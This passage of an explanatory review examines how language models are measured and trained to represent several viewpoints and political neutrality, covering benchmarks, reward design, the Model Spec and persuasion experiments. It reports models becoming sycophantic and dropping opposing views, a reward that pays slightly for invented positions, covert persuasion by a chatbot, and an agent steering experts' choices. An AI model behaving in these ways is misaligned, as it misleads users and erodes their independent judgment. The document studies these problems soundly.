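A coverage score does not penalize a model for making positions up. If a model lists all four real views from the minimum wage example and six that it invented, its coverage is perfect, but a reader would get a badly distorted picture of the debate. The model might also have found some of the real views by luck, since a long enough list will eventually include most of them.

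A benchmark of coverage therefore also needs to measure validity, which is whether people actually hold the positions in an answer. Wu and Bodhwani treat validity as part of the evidence for any claim of Overton pluralism, because a model can produce many different answers without representing anyone's opinion. One way to measure validity is to divide the number of real positions in an answer by the number of positions it lists. The model that listed ten positions would get 0.4. A model that named only the two most popular views would have perfect validity but a coverage of 0.5.

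Even together, the two scores leave out much of what makes a structured disagreement useful, including accuracy. One OvertonBench question is how old a child should be before a parent gives them alcohol, which depends partly on medical facts. If a group of participants had those facts wrong, an answer that endorsed their mistake could gain coverage and still be valid, because people do believe it. Questions of fact can also have several defensible answers, depending on which sources someone trusts. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 claims marked as disputed in Wikidata, a public database. None reliably acknowledged the disputes, and having them reason before answering did more harm than good.

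Coverage is also a weak measure of how good the arguments are. People may feel that an answer represents their view even if it omits their side's best argument. An answer could describe all six positions on gun control without mentioning a single crux, such as whether stricter laws would reduce shootings. Readability doesn't affect the score. A model would have to satisfy all 19 groups to get full marks on the question about firing government workers, and few people would want to read such an answer.

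### Telling one opinion from another

A model that can't tell a new opinion from a rewording of an old one may give a misleading account of a debate. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *PERSPECTRA*. They started with 762 opinions for and against claims on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo. For each opinion, they found five related Reddit comments and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a longer argument in the style of each comment. This gave them 3,810 arguments, each expressing a known opinion.

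Models then did three tasks: counting the distinct opinions in a passage, matching arguments to the opinions they came from, and deciding which side a mixed passage favored overall. In the counting task, the passages alternated between opinions. For example, a passage about whether video games are art opened with praise for their landscapes and character designs, turned to their commercial purpose, and later returned to how art moves people. Models tended to overcount, splitting one opinion into several.

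The models also had trouble with concessions. In one argument from the collection, the writer concedes that Marvel may be better at team stories but says that DC has stronger individual characters. A reader can easily tell that the writer prefers DC's characters, but a model may treat the concession as support for Marvel. This could be a problem for anyone who uses a model to summarize a debate, because good arguments often include concessions.

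Nie and colleagues checked a sample of 100 arguments by hand and found nearly all of them faithful to the original opinion, with an average score of 4.92 out of 5. But GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, so models might do better or worse on arguments that people wrote.

Overcounting also matters because researchers often use models to measure coverage. A model that counts a rewording as a separate view will overrate an answer that repeats a point, just as the formula for scoring argument maps does.

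### When the user reveals a belief

OvertonBench's questions don't reveal what the user thinks, but people often include their opinion when they ask a chatbot a question. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating an opinion changes the answer. They collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single claims, groups claims that make the same point into viewpoints, and uses a language model to check which viewpoints an answer contains.

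Coverage fell when the user stated a belief, because the models left out opposing views. A supporter of a $17 minimum wage might therefore hear fewer objections to it than someone who asked neutrally, although the supporter probably needs them more. This is a form of sycophancy. Cheon, by contrast, found that small models did not drift toward false balance when a user expressed doubt about settled science in a single message. Models may defend a scientific consensus more readily than they defend a range of opinions, but the two studies used different models and measures.

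Models also became worse at judging which opinions were popular when the user stated a belief. In one test, GPT-4.1 was given pairs of viewpoints from threads about personal disputes and had to pick the one with more votes. It was right 77.4 percent of the time when the user was neutral and 71.2 percent when the user had expressed an opinion. A weight-of-evidence statement from such a model could overstate how many people agree with the user.

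The measurements are rough. On a test of 100 pairs of texts, the model that checked whether an answer contained a viewpoint agreed with human raters 80 percent of the time. Most of its mistakes came from being too lenient, so it probably overstated coverage. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, since the same checker scored them all, but that is true only if the checker was equally lenient with each. A peer reviewer pointed out that the study measured coverage across several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally sees one. Reddit users, who are disproportionately men, also don't represent the public.

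### Training models to cover more views

One early way to increase coverage was to combine several models. Modular Pluralism, a system that Shangbin Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs a general language model with smaller models that each represent a community. Each community model responds to the user's question, and another model merges the responses into one answer. This takes more time and computing power than a single model, and the answer can only be as broad as the set of communities.

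*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tested how well Modular Pluralism predicts the division of opinion on survey questions from many countries. In 57 percent of the cases, no answer had the support of more than 60 percent of the country's respondents. In these divided cases, Modular Pluralism put too much weight on one answer and too little on the others. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar weakness in book reviews written by models. Some models and prompts came close to covering a broad range of perspectives, but the rarer ones appeared too seldom.

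Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead trained a single small model to give several perspectives without being asked. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The method works like this:

1. Collect descriptions of social situations, each with a list of at least five different perspectives on it. A model wrote the perspectives, and people reviewed most of them.
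2. Train a second program to recognize when two sentences express the same perspective.
3. Teach the main model to write its answers in a fixed format, with a list of perspectives followed by a summary.
4. Have the model write several answers about the same situation. Score each one for how many of the listed perspectives it covers, how different its own perspectives are from one another, and whether it follows the format.
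5. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored above the group's average, then repeat.

Step 4 uses one-to-one matching, so a model can't get credit for two perspectives by writing one vague sentence that resembles both. Suppose there are five reference perspectives and a model lists four. Three match references, and the fourth rewords one of those three. The model's coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its uniqueness is 3/4, or 0.75, because only three of its four perspectives are distinct.

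If the model adds a fifth perspective that nobody holds, coverage stays at 0.6 but uniqueness rises to 4/5, or 0.8, so the model gets a slightly higher reward for inventing a position. Fu and colleagues could fix this by penalizing each perspective that matches no reference, but that would also penalize real views missing from the reference list.

The main test of coverage estimated how well an answer expressed each reference perspective. Before training, a model with about 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, averaged 16.6, or 27.2 when the researchers explicitly asked it for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without being asked. Its accuracy was 37.4 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of an OpenAI model nearly seven times its size, and it beat a version of Modular Pluralism by 19.1 percent.

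These results show that even a small model can learn to cover more of a list, but we can't tell from them whether people who hold the views would feel well represented, because a model generated the list and a program did the scoring. Fu and colleagues also report good results on OvertonBench's questions, which is more encouraging because the viewpoints in that benchmark came from real people.

### Treating the two sides alike

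A model can cover both sides of an issue and still treat one better. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this by making the same request about matched political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, ten-point critique of Christianity. When asked for the same thing about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so a reader has to compare them to see the bias.

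Phan and colleagues score models on *sentiment consistency*, which measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric and framing for both subjects, and *helpfulness consistency*, which measures whether it engages with the requests. A model that hedges about everything scores well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness, and the opposite is true of a model that adopts whatever slant the user asks for. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency is an average over separate answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score the same as one that half-helped both.

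The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the sentiment prompts, another model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic, and a judge then gave the highest scores to answers midway between them. The reward multiplied this score by a separate helpfulness score, so an evasive answer received little or no reward even if it was balanced.

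| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The Qwen model that Phan and colleagues trained beat every other model they tested, including much larger ones. They used one model as the judge in training and a different one for the final scores, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned one judge's preferences. However, Qwen had been trained on the same kind of task as the test, and the other models presumably had not.

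This training does not teach a model to produce structured disagreements, and might discourage them. Phan and colleagues list "presenting both sides without resolution" among the habits that should lower a model's helpfulness score. That makes sense when a user asks for a critique of capitalism and gets a survey of opinions about it. But if the model learned to avoid such answers in general, it could become less useful to someone who asks an open question about the minimum wage. Symmetry can also conflict with accuracy, since an answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one may be false balance when the evidence favors one side.

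### Covering both sides and still recommending

A model can acknowledge both sides and still give a verdict. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which may prevent harm, and respecting the patient's freedom. A model drafted the cases, and physicians reviewed 110 and rejected 60.

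The researchers told the models to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, and asked them about each case ten times. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, but in 82 percent of the cases the typical model made the same recommendation in at least nine of its ten answers. The instructions required a choice, so the study doesn't show how often models would recommend an option without being told to choose. A model can also mention a value that favors the other option without making a good case for that option.

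Twenty-five physicians considered the same dilemmas and disagreed much more. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 percent of their votes. The models were about as consistent on these cases as on the ones where physicians mostly agreed, so a patient couldn't use a model's consistency to judge whether doctors would agree with it. The models differed from one another, and most had priorities within the physicians' range, but someone who uses only one chatbot gets only one set of priorities.

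A model that chose at random in divided cases would reproduce the physicians' disagreement but not help the patient. A better answer would recommend an option, explain which values count for and against it, and include how divided doctors are. For instance, an answer recommending the involuntary hold could add that 13 of 25 physicians also chose it and 12 would have let the patient go home.

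## What deployed chatbots say, and whether both sides accept it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. It revised the document on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that five values now underlie the rules. Two of them affect how a model should handle contested questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows and what it is unsure of, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty is a reason to answer plainly when the evidence is clear, and human agency is a reason to leave choices between values to the user.

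### OpenAI's rules for disputed topics

The version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), illustrates its rules on disputed topics with sample conversations. Under these rules, a model should give a balanced answer by default, answer plainly if there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, and generally argue for one side if the user asks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall.

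| Request | What OpenAI wanted the model to do |
|---|---|
| Say whether tall people should be allowed to play sports | Say yes, without a survey of perspectives |
| Describe jirgas, Afghan tribal councils | Explain why communities value them and why others criticize them |
| Argue that cities should limit buildings to three stories | Make the case |
| Change the mind of a user who thinks taxes are bad | Make the case for taxes |
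| Tell the story of Tiananmen Square | Describe the 1989 protests and massacre, and China's censorship of the subject |

OpenAI also told its models not to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, since a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Fisher and colleagues object to silence for much the same reason.

The difficulty is deciding which opposing views are valid. Hardly anyone thinks tall people should be kept out of sports, so that example doesn't help much with same-sex marriage, which some teachers consider a settled question and others an open one. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

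Other companies can build products on OpenAI's models and change the balanced default. In one sample conversation, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in the policy, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) promises that the company will never use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity. The default therefore protects ChatGPT users better than people who use the same model through another company's product.

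### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order barring "woke" AI from federal contracts. AI systems the government buys must show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*.

The demands for truth seeking and neutrality are compatible if the first applies to questions of fact and the second to questions of value. They conflict when one side regards an established fact as partisan. For example, a plain statement that vaccines don't cause autism may seem ideological to someone who believes they do.

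Later in 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions, drawn from American party platforms and what it called "culturally salient issues". The questions approached each topic from five political slants, and some were emotionally provocative. The company wanted to stop ChatGPT from acting as though it had political opinions, amplifying users' emotional language and covering contested topics one-sidedly. The same article criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias".

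Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also published a test of political even-handedness in 2025. It sets out its rules for Claude in a constitution, which according to Mowshowitz emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document emphasizes rules of action. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize the companies' tests for considering only liberal-conservative slant and for not asking people what they think of the answers.

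### Six models before the Swedish election

Researchers outside the companies have tested whether models are as neutral as their makers intend. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied six models in Swedish before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from online quizzes that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs, and wrote three versions of every request. One version described the proposal as a good idea, one described it as a bad idea, and a "neutral" one did neither. The 148,302 requests produced 146,350 usable texts.

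Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts by whether they argued for the proposal, argued against it, did some of both or refused the task. For the neutral requests, the table shows how many of the 107 proposals had at least half of a model's texts in the same category.

| Model | Neutral or balanced | Only arguments in favor | No category reached half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 | 23 |
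| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 48 |

On the other five proposals, GPT mostly argued in favor but included some reservations. No model mostly argued against any proposal.

The wording of the requests may explain why. Bruinsma and colleagues illustrate the neutral version with "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Most people given that task would argue for the euro, so a one-sided essay may only show that a model followed instructions. GPT's balance could even be a fault here, because OpenAI's rules say that a model should generally argue one side on request. Arguing in favor also doesn't indicate left-wing or right-wing views, since some of the proposals came from the left and some from the right.

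When the request did take a side, the models usually argued for that side. On average, each model argued in favor of the proposal at least 83 percent of the time when the request called it a good idea, and against it at least 97 percent of the time when the request called it a bad one.

Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each model's average position from −2 (against) to +2 (in favor). On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the other five averaged −0.03. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. But Grok's score on legal gender is an average of 12 texts that argued for the change, 25 that were neutral and 37 that argued against it. What a user read depended heavily on the kind of text they asked for.

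Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented the results as good news about party politics. All six models were closest on average to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The way the researchers measured distance makes this part of the study hard to interpret. They scored parties as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, with no neutral option. A model that scored 0 on everything would be 1 point away from a party that always answered "agree" or "disagree", and 2 points away from a party that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". A neutral model will therefore seem closest to whichever party gives the mildest answers, whatever its politics.

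The study is better evidence that GPT often wrote balanced texts, if Gemini sorted them correctly. The researchers had prepared a sample of 540 texts for people to check, but that check was unfinished. Chalmers also points out that each request was a single message, whereas a regular user's earlier conversations can affect the answer.

### Maximum equal approval

A model can write a balanced text that only one side considers fair. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, therefore proposed letting the two sides judge. Under his standard, *maximum equal approval*, the same percentage of people on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. He compared this to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

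Stray rejected the idea that a neutral model is one that never changes anyone's mind, because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. A company could train a model until conversations with it had no effect on how people planned to vote, but that model would have to leave out good arguments, or even make false claims, whenever the facts might have persuaded someone.

Stray and colleagues later made the definition more precise. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two opposing groups give to answer y to question x. The first step is to discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other gets more approval from one group and at least as much from the second. The answers that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, P(x). On the frontier, the only way to please one group more is to please the other less. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier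 with the smallest gap:

y* = the answer y in P(x) that minimizes |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose supporters and opponents of a $17 minimum wage rate five answers from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for $17 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Argues against $17 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Mentions both sides but spends longer on the case for $17 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
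| Gives each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the answer with a paragraph for each side. The other four answers are on the frontier, and that one has the smallest gap among them. OvertonBench, by contrast, gives a higher score for every additional viewpoint an answer covers. Under maximum equal approval, another viewpoint can hurt an answer by making it too long or by annoying one of the groups.

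The rule puts equality ahead of total approval, which can produce odd results. If one answer gets 0.61 from both groups and another gets 0.60 from supporters and 0.80 from opponents, both are on the frontier and the rule picks the first. That choice raises approval among supporters by 0.01 but lowers it among opponents by 0.19. Stray and colleagues got similar results on their data when they used ratios, and when they chose the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied group. The second alternative would also pick the first answer in this example.

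Equal approval also gives a small group as much say as a large one. That makes sense for an issue that divides the country roughly in half, but less sense when 95 percent of people are on one side. Stray and colleagues allow for other formulas that weight each side by its size. They can also adapt the method to more than two sides. The minimum wage debate would need this, since some people want a smaller raise or want to leave the decision to the states.

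### What 7,434 people thought of the answers

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they found ten questions that people had asked on Reddit, ranging from strongly for one side to strongly against it. They then collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all:

- Five were *default responses*, what GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick said without special instructions about balance.
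- Two were one-sided responses, in which GPT argued for one side or the other.
- One was a *balanced response*, in which GPT gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", "This AI response is fair" and one about whether they would use the model in the future. The researchers released the 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

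The converted ratings run from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 as the midpoint and 0.75 as "agree". A score of 0.68 is therefore mild approval, not approval by 68 percent of people. The table shows average approval among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue. The last column counts the issues on which each answer was the best compromise under the maximum equal approval rule.

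| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 issues |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 issues |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 issues |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | None |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | None |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | None |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | None |

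The balanced response was the best compromise on 60 percent of the issues. This was not guaranteed, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought GPT had chosen weak arguments for its position. The clearest comparison is with GPT's default response, because the same model wrote both. Instructing GPT to give each side a paragraph raised approval by 0.08 on the conservative side and lowered it by 0.03 on the liberal side.

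Grok's default response was almost equally popular with both sides, but it was on the Pareto frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, at least one other answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. If responses were ranked only by how evenly they pleased both sides, Grok's would have tied with the balanced response.

The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. About 186 people rated each type of answer on each issue, or roughly 93 on each side if the sides were equal. With so few raters, chance could easily decide which of two similar answers came out as the best compromise, but it is much less likely to explain a lead of twelve issues to three.

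### What balance costs

People liked an answer best when it argued for their own side. When the answer was balanced instead, average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, about 8 percent for each. Fairness ratings fell by 2 percent at most. Both sides still preferred the balanced answer by a wide margin to one that argued only for their opponents. A large drop in approval could have meant that a company offering balanced answers would lose users to one offering agreement.

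However, approval fell much more on some issues, by 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 percent among liberals on shifting police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. Someone who thinks abortion is killing may believe that a respectful paragraph defending it contributes to the harm. This fits Fogelin's account of abortion as a deep disagreement.

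The average loss may also understate how tempting a one-sided chatbot would be. Participants read only one answer on each issue, so they never had to choose between a balanced answer and one that agreed with them. A small difference in ratings could lead to a large difference in which chatbot people use, especially if they use it every day. Researchers could test this by giving people access to both kinds of chatbot for a month and seeing which one they go back to.

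### Why GPT seems neutral in one study and liberal in another

Bruinsma and colleagues found GPT the most balanced of six models, while Stray and colleagues found that its default responses had the largest liberal lean of five. In another American study, Westwood and colleagues also found a liberal slant when they asked people in 2025 whether models' answers favored Democrats or Republicans. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave the models different tasks and measured different things.

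In the Swedish study, a text counted as neutral if its arguments for and against a proposal were roughly balanced. An answer could meet this standard by giving each side of the minimum wage debate a paragraph, even if it called $17 "a living wage" throughout. An opponent of the raise would probably notice the phrase and approve of the answer less. PARETO would record this as a liberal lean, but the Swedish measure could miss it.

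The prompts also differed. Bruinsma and colleagues used impersonal language to ask for speeches and essays about a policy. Many of the Reddit questions in PARETO revealed the user's opinion, and people approved less of answers to emotionally or politically charged questions than of answers to neutral ones. Mundada and colleagues had found that models leave out opposing views when the user states a belief, which could be part of the reason.

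But the task can't explain everything. Röttger and colleagues gave models similar writing tasks about American politics and found that all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues, who report this result, suggest that the country matters, because Swedish politics is generally further to the left than American politics. A paragraph in favor of public health insurance could be near the middle of Swedish opinion but well to the left in America.

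A model's lean can also vary by issue. Most models' default responses were more popular with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with people's general ideology, so a test that asks only which party an answer favors could miss unfairness to one side of those issues. GPT's gap of 0.12 between liberals and conservatives fell to 0.01 when the researchers told it to give each side a paragraph. A default lean matters a great deal to users who never give such an instruction, but it is a poor guide to what a model will write when given a different one.

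It is also evidence that OpenAI had not fully achieved the balance it wanted by default. The company said in its 2025 rules that its models did not yet fully follow them. Newer models have since replaced GPT 5.4 and the others in the study, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Boilerplate and false both-sidesism

Participants also commented on the answers, and Stray and colleagues sorted the comments with help from language models. People gave low ratings to 4 percent of balanced answers, 7 percent of default answers and 14 percent of one-sided ones. Across all types, critics complained of generic talking points, oversimplified problems and answers that ignored the user's concerns. Some found it dehumanizing when a model weighed costs and benefits on a moral question.

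Balanced responses attracted fewer complaints about one-sidedness, but critics more often found them unclear or accused them of false balance. One person wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". That complaint is hard to accept, because vouchers involve several competing values. But the same complaint would be right about an answer that gave a paragraph to the claim that vaccines cause autism, so the number of these complaints can't show whether they are right.

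The boilerplate complaint is easier to act on. A paragraph for each side is little more than a pro-con list written in sentences, and it has the same weaknesses. An answer on the minimum wage could replace "critics worry about job losses" with CBO's estimate and its range, then explain why two people who accept that estimate might still disagree. PARETO shows that both sides will accept a basic form of structured disagreement, but not how they would react to a more detailed one, which they might find more useful or just longer.

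### Does approval mean an answer is good?

People can approve of an answer that teaches them nothing. Stray and colleagues did not test what participants had learned, and approval may be a poor substitute. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people were more satisfied with whichever format helped them less in catching a model's mistakes. Some PARETO comments show signs of learning. For example, one reader of Gemini's answer on the minimum wage hadn't considered that a raise could "hurt people as well". But other people may have approved of an answer because it repeated what they already knew in a pleasant tone.

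The seven statements don't solve this problem. They covered approval, bias, fairness, whether the answer included the participant's view, how well it summarized the issue, trust in the model and willingness to use it. Ratings on all seven were strongly correlated, and Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single underlying attitude they call "ideologically-motivated approval". If someone's opinion of an answer's politics also determines how well they think it summarizes the issue, their rating of the summary is weak evidence of its quality.

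Approval can also reward false balance. Suppose an answer states that vaccines don't cause autism. People who accept the evidence rate it 0.90, and people who believe in the link rate it 0.20. A second answer presents the two views as equally plausible, and each group rates it 0.55. Neither answer is rated higher by both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the second because its gap is zero.

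Stray and colleagues avoid this by limiting their definition to disputes about values. They asked whether people favored a carbon tax, for example, not whether the climate was changing. This limit is reasonable, but someone has to decide which questions fall within it, and they can't do that from approval ratings. Many of the 20 issues also depend partly on facts. A model trained to maximize equal approval on the minimum wage might learn to leave out any estimate of job losses, because the number would annoy one side or the other.

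The researchers suggest that the rule might encourage accuracy by itself. Since an answer needs approval from people who disagree, each side has a reason to look for errors that favor its opponents and mark the answer down. The researchers have not tested this hypothesis.

Errors plausibly lower approval when readers can recognize them. If an answer claimed that a $17 minimum wage would put nobody out of work, many opponents of the raise would object. But if it put CBO's estimate at 2 million lost jobs instead of 0.7 million, few supporters would know the correct figure. Both sides would also have little reason to object to an error that flattered them both, and either side might rate a response lower for a true statement it disliked. Researchers could test this by planting different kinds of errors in balanced responses and seeing which ones lower approval. A short quiz afterward would show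 whether the people who approved had learned anything.

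## Experiments in which people talk with a model

People in the PARETO study each read a finished answer and rated it. A conversation might influence people more, since a model can respond to what a particular person believes and keep answering objections. Researchers also question people after a conversation, and often before it, which can show things that ratings don't, such as whether people changed their minds, learned anything or came to like their opponents more.

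### What happens when a model takes a side

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people pick up a model's political leanings by talking to it. The 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned them a three-minute chat or no chat, then asked whether they supported the proposal. Most of the chats used models that had leaned furthest left or right on the topic in earlier tests. The researchers told some of these models to argue for their side and the others only to stay on topic.

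Models instructed to argue moved people toward their side by 10.6 percentage points more than models with similar leanings but no such instruction. Models without the instruction had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. The liberal lean that Stray and colleagues found in most default responses may therefore reduce conservatives' approval of a model somewhat without changing many opinions, at least within three minutes.

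Another group talked with a model instructed to present both sides. On average, their opinions were no different from those of people who had no conversation. But the average could hide changes that cancelled out, for example, if some supporters of a tax cut became doubtful and an equal number of opponents came to support it. The researchers recorded each person's opinion only once, after the chat, so they couldn't measure individual changes. They also didn't test what people had learned.

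*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a much longer experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

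Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because chatbots can't force anyone to sit through a persuasive conversation. This is reassuring about people who mostly ask for recipes and help with email, but someone who asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the minimum wage has chosen to have the conversation. If the chatbot argues for one side, that person's situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models are better at this kind of argument than human experts.

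People may defer even more when they are working with a model. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists chose that option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Afterward, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The agent always argued honestly, making the best case it could for its option, but it still largely decided questions on which experts could reasonably differ.

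### DeliberationBench

Most chatbots are not instructed to argue for a side. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied how ordinary conversations with them affect political opinions, and compared the results with those of deliberative polls such as America in One Room. They treat the polls as a standard for healthy influence. People who disagree about which way opinion should move can still accept this standard if they agree that the polls change minds fairly.

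The researchers took 65 proposals about taxes, benefits, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. A quarter of the participants formed a control group and talked about travel instead. On average, conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

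About 44 percent of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points, in either direction, on the political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. Some of this movement was probably noise, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

More importantly, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after ten minutes with a chatbot as it had in the polls after a weekend of deliberation. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so it seems to come from discussing the proposals and not just from using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although people rated some as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

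The average distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls, but its change after the chats (+0.03) was indistinguishable from zero. People's views became slightly more spread out after the chats, whereas they had become less spread out in the polls. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the control group's views may have spread out too.

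### Why the parties stayed apart

These results are compatible because both parties can move in the same direction without getting closer. The gap narrows only if one party moves further than the other, as Republicans did on refugees in Dallas.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have prevented this. A Democrat who praises a proposal to give every adult $1,000 a month might hear mostly about its benefits, while a Republican who criticizes it might hear mostly about its cost. Mundada and colleagues found that models leave out opposing views once a user states a belief, which makes this explanation plausible, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test it. A test could count the opposing arguments in each transcript and check whether people who heard more of them moved further toward the other party.

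Other explanations are also plausible. People chatting with a model don't meet members of the other party or hear how a policy would affect them. They may also learn about different parts of the issue, because a chat mostly covers whatever the participant brings up, while everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing. Finally, the chats last ten minutes, much less than the weekend given to a deliberative poll.

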